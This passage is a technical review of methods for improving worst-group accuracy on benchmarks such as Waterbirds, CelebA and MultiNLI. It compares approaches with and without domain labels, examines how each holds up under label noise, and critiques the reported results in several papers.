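Deep feature reweighting uses an L1 penalty on balanced data to favour features that identify the class. Stromberg and colleagues argue that a strong penalty on unbalanced data favours the spurious feature instead, so the classifier should make its mistakes mainly on the minority. SELF also looks for mistakes, but its misclassification version uses those of the network's original last layer, which may be less biased.

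Replacing the penalty in the first step with an ordinary ℓ2 penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments, but by only 0.3 points on Waterbirds.

### Scores with flipped labels

Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer on half of each validation set, with flipped domain labels, and kept the other half clean for tuning. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over ten random sets of flips. Colored MNIST is a two-class version of MNIST in which the colour matches the class for 90% of the digits. The methods in the last two columns use no domain labels in retraining, so the flips do not affect their results. "Class only" means balancing in the same way, but by class alone.

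| Benchmark | Balancing | 0% wrong | 5% | 10% | 20% | RAD-UW | Class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | group downsampling | 86.1 | 84.1 | 83.0 | 78.8 | 83.5 | 74.5 |
| CelebA | group upweighting | 86.1 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 78.7 | 83.5 | 73.9 |
| MultiNLI | group downsampling | 73.2 | 68.0 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 65.5 |
| MultiNLI | group upweighting | 74.3 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 68.5 | 65.1 |
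| Colored MNIST | group downsampling | 95.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 93.2 | 94.1 | 91.5 |
| Colored MNIST | group upweighting | 95.2 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 91.9 |
| Waterbirds | group downsampling | 92.1 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 91.4 |
| Waterbirds | group upweighting | 90.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 92.5 | 91.4 |
| CivilComments | group downsampling | 80.7 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| CivilComments | group upweighting | 81.1 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 80.7 | 81.6 | 81.5 |

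Waterbirds and CivilComments are poor tests of noise in domain labels because even correct labels hardly help on either dataset. The Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, so π is 1/4 once the classes are balanced, and flipping domain labels leaves the group shares unchanged. In CivilComments, the classes are very unequal in size but the domains are not, and class balancing alone does as well as group balancing.

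The loss at 5% noise is largest on MultiNLI, where group upweighting drops 5.1 points. Negation is so rare there that a few wrong labels are enough to outnumber the correct ones in the small groups. Half of the validation set contains about 307 entailment pairs with a negation word and 13,475 without. With 5% of the labels wrong, only 30% of the entailment pairs labeled as having negation actually have it. On CelebA, about 55% of the examples labeled as blond men would still be men.

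### Whether RAD-UW wins at 5% noise

The abstract states that RAD-UW outperforms methods that rely on domain labels "even with only 5% noise" on several datasets. At 5% noise, however, the better of the two balancing methods beats RAD-UW by 0.5 points on CelebA and by 0.7 on both MultiNLI and Colored MNIST. RAD-UW beats both methods only on Waterbirds and CivilComments, where it also beats them without noise. At 10% noise it leads on CelebA and MultiNLI, and at 15% it also leads on Colored MNIST.

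The exact crossing point is uncertain. On CelebA, a half-point lead amounts to about one test photograph of a blond man. The paper also reports two different sets of CelebA results for what appears to be the same group downsampling method. The main table gives 86.1% without noise and 83.0% at 10% noise, while a table on model averaging gives 84.1% and 76.4%.

RAD-UW also depends on correct domain labels for tuning. Stromberg and colleagues choose its two penalties and its weight by worst-group accuracy on the clean half of the validation set. They try 20 values for each penalty and 5 for the weight, for up to 2,000 combinations, compared with 20 for group upweighting.

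Anyone who has those correct labels can retrain on some of them instead of using the noisy half. LaBonte and colleagues reached 88.7% on CelebA with 368 correctly labelled photographs, higher than every CelebA score in the table. The two ways of using the noisy half compared in this experiment may therefore not be the best choice for someone who has the clean half.

### The price of ignoring correct labels

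The loss from ignoring correct labels is the worst-group accuracy of the better balancing method minus that of RAD-UW when the labels have no noise. For the loss from trusting noisy labels, we subtract in the other order, using the accuracies at 20% noise. Both columns are in points, and negative values are gains.

| Benchmark | Lost by ignoring correct labels | Lost by trusting labels with 20% errors |
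|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| MultiNLI | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Colored MNIST | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Waterbirds | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| CivilComments | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Stromberg and colleagues describe the loss from ignoring correct labels as minimal compared with the loss from trusting labels with errors, and conclude that ignoring the labels is safest when their quality is in doubt. For RAD-UW, that is true on CelebA but not on MultiNLI or Colored MNIST, where the loss from ignoring correct labels is about twice the loss from trusting labels with 20% errors.

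The conclusion for MultiNLI changes if SELF replaces RAD-UW. LaBonte and colleagues reported 72.2% for the misclassification version of SELF, which would reduce the loss from ignoring correct labels to 2.1 points and raise the loss from trusting bad ones to 6.3. But Stromberg and colleagues got only 64.0% with their own implementation of SELF, below the 65.4% of a plain refit. On the other three datasets that both groups tested, their scores were within about two points of the published ones.

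They suggest that MultiNLI's weaker spurious correlation may explain the failure, but this does not explain why the original experiment succeeded on the same data. SELF starts from the network's original last layer, so a difference between the two base networks could also be the cause. Until someone resolves the disagreement, doing without domain labels on MultiNLI could lose from 2 to 6 points.

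### How often real annotators are wrong

Stromberg and colleagues justify studying noise by citing a finding that up to 40% of human labels can be wrong, and they consider similar rates likely for domain labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), the source of the figure, collected new human labels for two sets of small photographs. About 18% of the labels were wrong with 10 classes to choose from, and 40.2% with 100. In an earlier collection for the 10-class photographs, which had stricter checks on its workers, about 5% of the labels were wrong. These are class labels, and choosing among 100 kinds of object is much harder than answering a yes-or-no question about a domain.

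CelebA offers more direct evidence. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 of its photographs. The two disagreed on 23 photographs about whether the person was male, the usual domain, and on 101 about whether the person had blond hair, the usual class. The researchers then audited the dataset's own labels and found errors in 4.2% of the "male" labels and 0.18% of the "not male" labels. Given the mix of men and women in the training set, the overall error rate is about 1.9%, well below the lowest noise level that Stromberg and colleagues tested.

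Even a low overall rate of wrong labels can do harm in a rare group. The audit implies that about 3% of the women are labelled "male". If blond women are mislabelled at the same rate, roughly 700 of the 1,387 training photographs labelled as blond men show women. The audit gives no separate figure for blond people, and its 4.2% is based on 21 photographs, so this calculation is a reason to check the group's labels but not a reliable estimate of how many are wrong.

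Real label errors also apparently depend on the picture, which the theorem's noise model rules out. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA, and the "male" label differed in only 12 of them. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 1.9%, it would differ in about 190.

Noisy group labels cause a similar gradual decline in a different task. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) compresses a training set into a few synthetic examples per class, using demographic labels to avoid favouring any group. On a set of face images, its measure of unfairness rose from 15.7% with correct labels to 38.5% at 50% noise. Accuracy also fell, and the method lost most of its advantage in accuracy once there was any noise.

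### Wrong class labels mislead methods that look for mistakes

Methods that infer the minority from a model's mistakes avoid errors in the domain labels, but they are very sensitive to errors in the class labels, because a wrong label looks like a mistake by the model. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee et al., 2022) randomly flipped class labels in the training data and retrained several methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

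| Method | Waterbirds, clean | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | CelebA, clean | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 71.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 78.8 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 88.7 | 87.2 | 80.3 | 89.9 | 73.5 | 67.4 |
| Entropy-based debiasing | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 |

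At 20% label noise on Waterbirds, Just Train Twice does far worse than random guessing. About 700 of the 3,498 landbirds on land are labeled "waterbird". If the method treats all of these as mistakes and copies each one 100 times, the second model trains on about 70,000 landbirds on land with the wrong label and 2,800 with the right one, so it learns to classify landbirds on land as waterbirds.

The method in the bottom row, from Oh and colleagues, selects examples by the first model's uncertainty instead of its mistakes. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

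H(x) = −Σ_y p(y | x) · log p(y | x),

which does not contain the recorded class. Suppose a model gives an ordinary landbird on land a 97% probability of being a landbird, but its recorded class is "waterbird". Its loss is 3.5 and its entropy 0.13. A correctly labelled bird that the model finds completely ambiguous has a loss of 0.69 and an entropy of 0.69. Selecting by loss picks the wrong label, while selecting by entropy picks the ambiguous bird.

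This works only if the first model has not memorized the wrong labels and makes low-confidence predictions on the minority, rather than confident ones based on the background. Oh and colleagues therefore use a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, penalize overconfident predictions and average several versions of the model. Their method is stable under label noise, but with clean labels it scores 6 to 7 points below Spread Spurious Attribute.

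### Repairing class labels from their neighbours

Another approach corrects the class labels before looking for mistakes. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, replace each example's recorded class with the majority class among the k examples with the most similar network features. If all 11 neighbours of an image truly belong to its class and 20% of labels are wrong at random, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time, but noisier labels require more neighbours.

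The repair relies on features that cluster by class. The same researchers advise against using it for domain labels, because ERM training does not push a network to cluster images by domain in the same way.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for different shares of wrong class labels. The first five rows come from the 2024 paper, where the network trained on clean labels and only the retraining half had errors. The last three come from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, where the labels used in the original training also had errors.

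| Method | Errors in | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group upweighting, correct domain labels | retraining data | 91.6 | 90.9 | 88.3 | 84.8 |
| RAD-UW | retraining data | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 |
| RAD-UW after repair | retraining data | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 |
| SELF | retraining data | 92.8 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| SELF after repair | retraining data | 92.7 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 82.4 |
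| RAD-UW after repair | all training | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO, with domain labels | all training | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Optimal transport reweighting | all training | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

Domain labels add almost nothing in this Waterbirds comparison when the class labels are clean. When 10% of the class labels are wrong, group upweighting leads RAD-UW by 11.6 points, but repairing the labels for RAD-UW cuts the lead to 0.2 points. This last comparison somewhat favours RAD-UW, since group upweighting could use the repaired labels too.

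The repair is much weaker when the network itself was trained on wrong labels. At 30% noise, RAD-UW scores 68.9% after repair, 18 points lower than in the original experiment. Stromberg and colleagues expected features to tolerate noise fairly well, and a test in the journal paper on RAD-UW partly supports this. When 20% of the base network's training labels were wrong, RAD-UW fell only from 92.5% to 86.1% on Waterbirds, while SELF, which reuses the network's last layer, fell from 92.8% to 67.4%.

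Domain labels do not protect Group DRO from wrong class labels either. If it forms groups from the recorded class, a mislabelled example goes into the wrong group even when its domain label is right. If 10% of class labels were wrong, about 350 landbirds on land would join the group of waterbirds on land, which would have only about 50 correctly labelled members.

Errors confined to the minority groups are even harder to repair. On Waterbirds, RAD-UW's score after repair fell from 88.1% to 7.5% as the share of wrong class labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%. Above 50%, most of a minority image's close neighbours are likely to have the wrong label too, so the vote keeps the wrong label.

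Optimal transport reweighting still reached 78.3% at that level because it uses a limited set of correctly labelled validation images as a reference. It compares each training image with those from the minority group of its recorded class, and gives little weight to images that do not resemble them. The method of Qiao and colleagues also relies on a limited, clean target set with group labels. It lost very little worst-group accuracy when up to 40% of the class labels in its retraining data were wrong, and it gave almost all the mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero.

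## Methods that see no domain label at any stage

The methods for coping with noisy labels still used some correct domain labels, if only to choose settings. Several newer methods use none until the final test. On the standard benchmarks, they come within a few points of methods that use full domain labels. But they cannot work on every dataset, because images and classes alone do not determine which cue is spurious.

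### Two problems with the same data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves this with an example based on coloured handwritten digits. Every image has a shape (0 or 1), a colour (red or green) and a class, and the training images come in two batches of equal size.

In the first problem, shape is the core cue and matches the class in 75% of the images in both batches. Colour is spurious and matches the class in 80% of images in one batch and 90% in the other. In the second problem, colour is the core cue and matches the class in 85% of images in both batches, while shape matches it in 80% in one and 70% in the other. Pooling the batches makes the data from the two problems identical.

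| Cues that match the class | If shape is core | If colour is core | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 63.75% |
| Only shape | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 11.25% |
| Only colour | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 21.25% |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 3.75% |

A method that uses only images and classes has the same input in both problems, so it has no basis for producing different classifiers. The spurious cue is colour in the first problem and shape in the second, and it matches the class for only 10% of the test images. A classifier that follows shape scores 75% on the first test and 10% on the second, while one that follows colour scores 10% and 85%. A record of which batch each image came from would identify the core cue, because only that cue matches the class equally often in both batches.

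The experimental results are consistent with this. Invariant risk minimization is the only method in the table that uses batch labels. It looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every batch. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

| Method | Batch labels | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
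| Environment Inference for Invariant Learning | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimization | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Environment inference matches the labelled method on the first problem and trails it by 67 points on the second.

Theorem 1 in the paper extends the argument beyond digits. If core features X_v and spurious features X_s that are related to the class generate a joint distribution P(X, Y), then another process generates the same P(X, Y) with a different set of core features, which includes some of the old spurious ones. Neither more data nor an unlabelled validation set can help, because both processes generate the same distribution.

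The theorem implies that a method without domain labels can succeed on a dataset only if it makes an assumption that happens to be true of that dataset. It does not predict failure on any particular dataset. Just Train Twice assumes that a briefly trained network follows the spurious cue. The newer methods make related assumptions but don't need domain labels to choose when to stop.

### Cross-risk minimization

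Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, introduce cross-risk minimization, or XRM, which infers groups for both the training and the validation set:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves and train one network on each.
2. During training, run each example through the network that does not train on it. If that network predicts a different class with probability p, change the example's class label to the prediction with probability (p − 1/K) · K/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes.
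3. Repeat this with different settings, and keep the pair of networks for which the most labels differ from the originals at the end.
4. Go back to the original labels and mark every example that at least one of the two networks gets wrong.
5. Treat each combination of class and mark as a group, and use these groups for training and model selection.

With two classes, a wrong prediction made with 95% confidence changes the label 90% of the time, and one made with 60% confidence changes it 20% of the time. The changes are meant to make the networks worse. For example, a landbird on water relabeled as a "waterbird" supports the rule that water means waterbird. In the ideal case, both networks end up wrong on every minority example and right on all the others.

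XRM is based on the assumption that networks learn the spurious cue more easily and earlier than the core cue, so a confident mistake on an example the network was not trained on indicates a minority example. Wrong class labels could therefore cause XRM to misidentify minority examples, as they did with Just Train Twice.

They compared three sources of groups: the classes alone, the true groups and the XRM groups. They used each source for both training and model selection. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four standard benchmarks.

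| Training method | Classes only | True groups | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.0 | 66.9 | 64.7 |
| Group upweighting | 66.4 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Group downsampling | 65.8 | 73.6 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 67.7 | 80.5 | 80.4 |

With Group DRO, the XRM groups are practically as good as the true ones, but they are less reliable when used only for model selection. ERM uses no groups in training, so its row shows the effect of selection alone, and the XRM groups recover only 0.7 of the 2.9 points there. On CivilComments, the ERM model scored 64.7% when selected by XRM groups, 67.2% when selected by worst-class accuracy, and 74.0% when selected by the true groups.

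Pezeshki and colleagues also report an average over seven datasets, in which Group DRO scores 78.1% with XRM groups and 70.1% with groups from human labels. The entire lead comes from one dataset of coloured digits, where the scores are 69.7% and 10.1%. XRM isolates the digits with unusual colours in that dataset, and the human labels evidently do not. Over the other six datasets, the human labels are ahead by an average of 0.6 points. On the second problem of Lin and colleagues, where colour is the core cue, XRM would presumably isolate the same digits and push the classifier towards shape, the wrong cue.

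### Sorting examples into easy and hard branches

Garg and colleagues also start from a model's mistakes, but they repeat the sorting and keep the inferred groups in the finished classifier, which they call a neural classification tree. The first network trains for one to three passes over the data. Within each class, the examples it classifies correctly go to an easy branch and the rest to a hard branch. The network then gets a separate output for each branch and is trained to predict an example's branch. It outputs the class that the highest-scoring branch belongs to. Another round can split the branches again.

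On Waterbirds, the hard branches contained 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the hard branch for blond people contained 73% of the men. But the easy branch contained 74% of the blond women, who outnumber the blond men 16 to 1 in the training data. If the remaining women all went to the hard branch, men would make up just 15% of it.

Garg and colleagues choose the settings and the number of rounds by the lowest validation accuracy among the inferred groups. They tested whether this score ranks the stages of a training run in the same order as true worst-group accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.92 on CelebA and 0.87 on Waterbirds, but 0.43 on the digit task with a rare numeral 8, where the first network already classifies many minority examples correctly. Because the test only compared stages within a run, it does not establish that the score can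 rank the 50 to 100 settings they tried on each dataset, which is harder. The score is also a poor estimate of true worst-group accuracy. On CelebA it averaged 70% after the second round, when true worst-group accuracy on the test set was 86%.

### Blurring the training images

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for minority examples after training has finished, when the loss is near zero for every group. Kumar assumes that the network classifies majority examples by a shared rule but memorizes minority examples individually, which makes its predictions on the minority examples fragile. Kumar blurs every training image and flags those whose prediction changes. This takes two passes through the finished network and needs no threshold or early stopping point. Each class then has a flagged and an unflagged group, and Kumar trains a second network on all four groups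 in equal proportions.

The table shows the share of each Waterbirds group that Kumar flags, and the test accuracy (%) after ERM, after balancing the flagged groups, and after balancing the true groups.

| Group | Training images | Flagged | ERM | Flagged groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 99.7 | 97.8 | 96.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% | 77.8 | 81.0 | 89.7 |
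| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.3 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 93.6 | 93.5 | 91.9 |

The flags cover 169 of the 240 minority images, compared with about 118 in the error set of Just Train Twice. They also cover 293 majority images, most of them landbirds on land. As a result, landbirds on water make up about 9% of the second network's training examples instead of 25%, which may be why their accuracy is 8.7 points lower than with true groups. The background still matches the class in 78% of the examples, down from 95%.

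Worst-group accuracy rises from 57.3% to 80.8%, against 85.8% with true labels, so the flags close 82% of the gap. All three networks share the same architecture, starting weights and number of passes, so the comparison fairly measures how well the flags replace labels for upweighting. But 85.8% is a low reference point. Idrissi and colleagues reached 87.6% with group upweighting and Sagawa and colleagues reached 88.0%, while Group DRO reached 91.4% and deep feature reweighting 92.9%. Measured against the last two, the flags would close 69% and 66% of the gap.

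The result comes from one dataset and one training run, and Kumar did not vary the strength of the blur. How well blurring works may also depend on the dataset. It removes fine detail such as the shape of a beak but preserves large areas of colour, so on Waterbirds it damages the core cue more than the spurious one. A prediction could then flip because the network can use only the background, whether or not it memorized the image. With a fine-grained spurious cue, such as a small watermark, the same blur might flag the wrong examples.

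### Distances from the class means

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, find the minority by its position among the features of a trained network. They assume that the spurious feature is stronger than the core one. In their model of the data, the core feature is +1 or −1 according to the class, and the spurious feature is +B or −B and agrees with the class for a share ρ of the examples. The mean of the positive class then lies at ((2ρ − 1)B, 1), and a minority example of that class lies at (−B, 1). It is closer to the mean of the other class when

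(2ρ − 1) · B² > 1.

B has to exceed only 1.05 when ρ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, but 2.2 when ρ = 0.6. The method therefore needs either a strong correlation or a very prominent cue.

Li and colleagues split each class into examples closer to their own class's mean and examples closer to another class's mean. They average the means of the two parts with equal weight to estimate what the class mean would be in balanced data. They then rescale each feature separately to bring the examples close to this estimate, which should suppress the spurious features, and refit the classifier. The correction takes seconds and uses class labels from the validation set, but no domain labels. They report the last checkpoint instead of selecting one.

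Their average over the four benchmarks is 82.0%, the same as Group DRO's. The averages match because of CivilComments, where Group DRO scores 69.9% against their 79.5%. On the other three benchmarks, Group DRO leads by 3.2 points on average, mostly because of CelebA and MultiNLI.

The Waterbirds score (91.1%) is weak evidence that the inferred groups help, because the class-balanced refit of LaBonte and colleagues reached 92.6% on validation images without using any groups. The groups contain some information, since learning the rescaling with random groups instead lowered the score to 74.0%. On CelebA, the method reached 84.3%, compared with 73.7% for the class-balanced refit, so the inferred groups probably matter more there. On the chest X-rays of CheXpert, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, but class upweighting had already reached 73.7% in the experiments of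 Yang and colleagues.

*ProME*, by Wang and colleagues, uses class means in a similar way during training. An example's margin is its similarity to the mean of its own class minus its similarity to the mean of the other class. The method splits the training set at the median margin and penalizes differences in loss between the halves. A median split cannot isolate a small minority. If 5% of the examples are in the minority, the low-margin half is at most 10% minority, even when the margins sort the examples perfectly.

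Wang and colleagues then refit the last layer on validation data with group labels and use the same labels to choose the final network, so the method is not label-free. It scores 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments, all higher than the Group DRO scores listed in the paper. The labelled refit seems to account for most of this performance. On Waterbirds, four versions of the first stage scored between 69.0% and 81.2% before the refit and between 90.3% and 91.6% after it. The version without any penalty, which does not use the split, scored 0.4 points higher than the standard version after the refit.

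### The gap that remains

The table compares the four methods that use no domain labels for training or selection. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy for ERM, the method and the labelled reference, as reported in the method's own paper. The reference is group upweighting for Kumar and Group DRO for the others.

| Method | Waterbirds | Share of the gap closed | CelebA | Share of the gap closed |
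|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRM with Group DRO | 66.4 / 88.1 / 86.5 | 108% | 54.3 / 89.1 / 88.3 | 102% |
| Neural classification tree | 63.3 / 88.0 / 90.7 | 90% | 40.3 / 86.1 / 89.3 | 93% |
| Blur flags | 57.3 / 80.8 / 85.8 | 82% | not tested | |
| Distances from class means | 72.6 / 91.1 / 91.4 | 99% | 47.2 / 84.3 / 88.9 | 89% |

The ERM scores differ by up to 15 points on one dataset, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods. A better comparison is with the ERM models that Idrissi and colleagues tuned on labelled validation sets, which reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. All the methods in the table except Kumar's beat both scores, whereas Idrissi and colleagues had found no label-free method that could match labelled tuning on average. On this evidence, domain labels are no longer necessary for good worst-group accuracy on these two datasets.

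Methods that use no domain labels may not do as well on a new dataset. Researchers have tested methods on Waterbirds and CelebA since 2019 and know which cues these datasets contain. Developers can discard ideas that do badly on the true groups, even if the finished method never uses those groups. On less familiar datasets the gains are smaller. The neural classification tree scored 93.7% on the digit task with a rare 8, compared with 93.9% for ERM and 96.8% for Group DRO. On photographs of skin lesions without coloured patches, the tree, ERM and Group DRO all scored between 0.922 and 0.924 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

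### Labels from software and other models

Software can also produce domain labels first, which are then passed to a method that requires them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tests this with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy computes a heatmap of the regions in each image that influenced the network's prediction, then groups similar heatmaps. For example, a cluster of landbirds whose heatmaps highlight the background would suggest that the network is using the background as a cue.

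The study used small datasets with strong spurious correlations. Most had 800 training images, with 8 in each minority group, and 200 validation images, with 2 in each minority group. The researchers trained one biased network per dataset and applied every correction to that network. Two corrections, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, use domain labels to find the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the spurious cue. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalizes the network for responding to it.

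SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over those five, which favours SpRAy by leaving out its failures. (The text says that the symmetric version of a task about smiling was left out, but the tables include it and omit the asymmetric one.)

| Correction | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3 | 22.3 |
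| Deep feature reweighting | 44.0 | 38.6 |
| Group DRO | 51.2 | 48.7 |
| P-ClArC | 52.0 | 41.1 |
| RR-ClArC | 57.8 | 48.4 |

The SpRAy labels helped, but they were 2 to 11 points worse than the true labels. Their quality depended on how simple the cue was. They were almost perfect when the cue was background brightness. When it was watermark opacity, only 20% of the 30 images in one supposed minority group had the right domain label. On CelebA, SpRAy grouped people by background colour instead of gender. Background colour may have been another real spurious cue in the small sample, but there were no labels to check this.

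SpRAy also still required human work, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels. The researchers drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings. They knew which cue they were looking for and doubt that someone without that knowledge could reproduce the results.

The study's conclusion that manual annotation is the only broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy seems too strong. XRM also labels every training and validation example, although nobody has shown that it would work with eight minority images. Automatic clustering of heatmaps can also succeed on larger data. ExMap uses this approach without group labels and scores 92.5% on Waterbirds in Garg and colleagues' table.

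The most accurate correction in the study, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses no domain labels directly. It generates altered images that change the network's prediction, has a teacher judge whether the class has really changed, and adds the images whose class has not changed to the training set. Its worst-group accuracy averages 64.1% on the same five datasets. But it generated four altered images for every original, or about 4,000 for a typical dataset, and the teacher had to judge each one. In the experiments, the teacher was a network trained on group-balanced data, which can't be assembled without domain labels. In practice, the teacher would be a human expert, and judging 4,000 images could take more work than labelling the domain of 1,000.

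A vision-language model could supply the domain labels instead, for example by answering whether the background of a Waterbirds photograph is land or water. Nobody would have to annotate each image, but somebody would still have to think of asking about the background. Li and colleagues cite work that uses language models to suggest likely biases, which could help with that step. The theorem of Lin and colleagues does not rule out this approach, because the outside model adds information that the images and classes do not contain. Its mistakes would still matter, since group balancing can lose several points of accuracy when even 5% of the domain labels are wrong.

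Lin and colleagues suggest using metadata, such as the time or place of a recording, as outside information that is easier to obtain. Their method learns to divide the examples into environments from the metadata alone. It looks for the division in which a shared classifier does worst compared with separate classifiers for each environment, and trains the features to make that difference small. They prove that this identifies the core features when the metadata meets certain conditions, and report results comparable to those with true environment labels.

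### Validation groups with two examples

With two validation images in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose there are two minority groups and a classifier has a true accuracy of 50% on each. It has a 1/16 chance of classifying all four validation images correctly. Among 50 independent classifiers of this kind, there is a 96% chance that at least one gets all four right. A classifier with a true accuracy of 90% has a 34% chance of making at least one mistake on the same images.

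The results in the reproducibility study are erratic. On the symmetric smiling task, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 40.8% with the poor SpRAy labels but only 4.8% with true labels, below the 7.3% of the uncorrected network. RR-ClArC went from 53.6% to 75.2% on a dataset where the two sets of labels were almost identical. These differences are far larger than most of the gaps between methods that use domain labels and methods that don't.

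These experiments also do not give a good estimate of what labelled methods can do. The researchers applied Group DRO to a network that had already fitted most of its training data, which left little loss to reweight. For deep feature reweighting, they used 32 images from the training set, most of which the network already classified perfectly, although the method works much better on images the network has not trained on. Correct labels for eight training and two validation images per minority group were not enough to make either method reliable.
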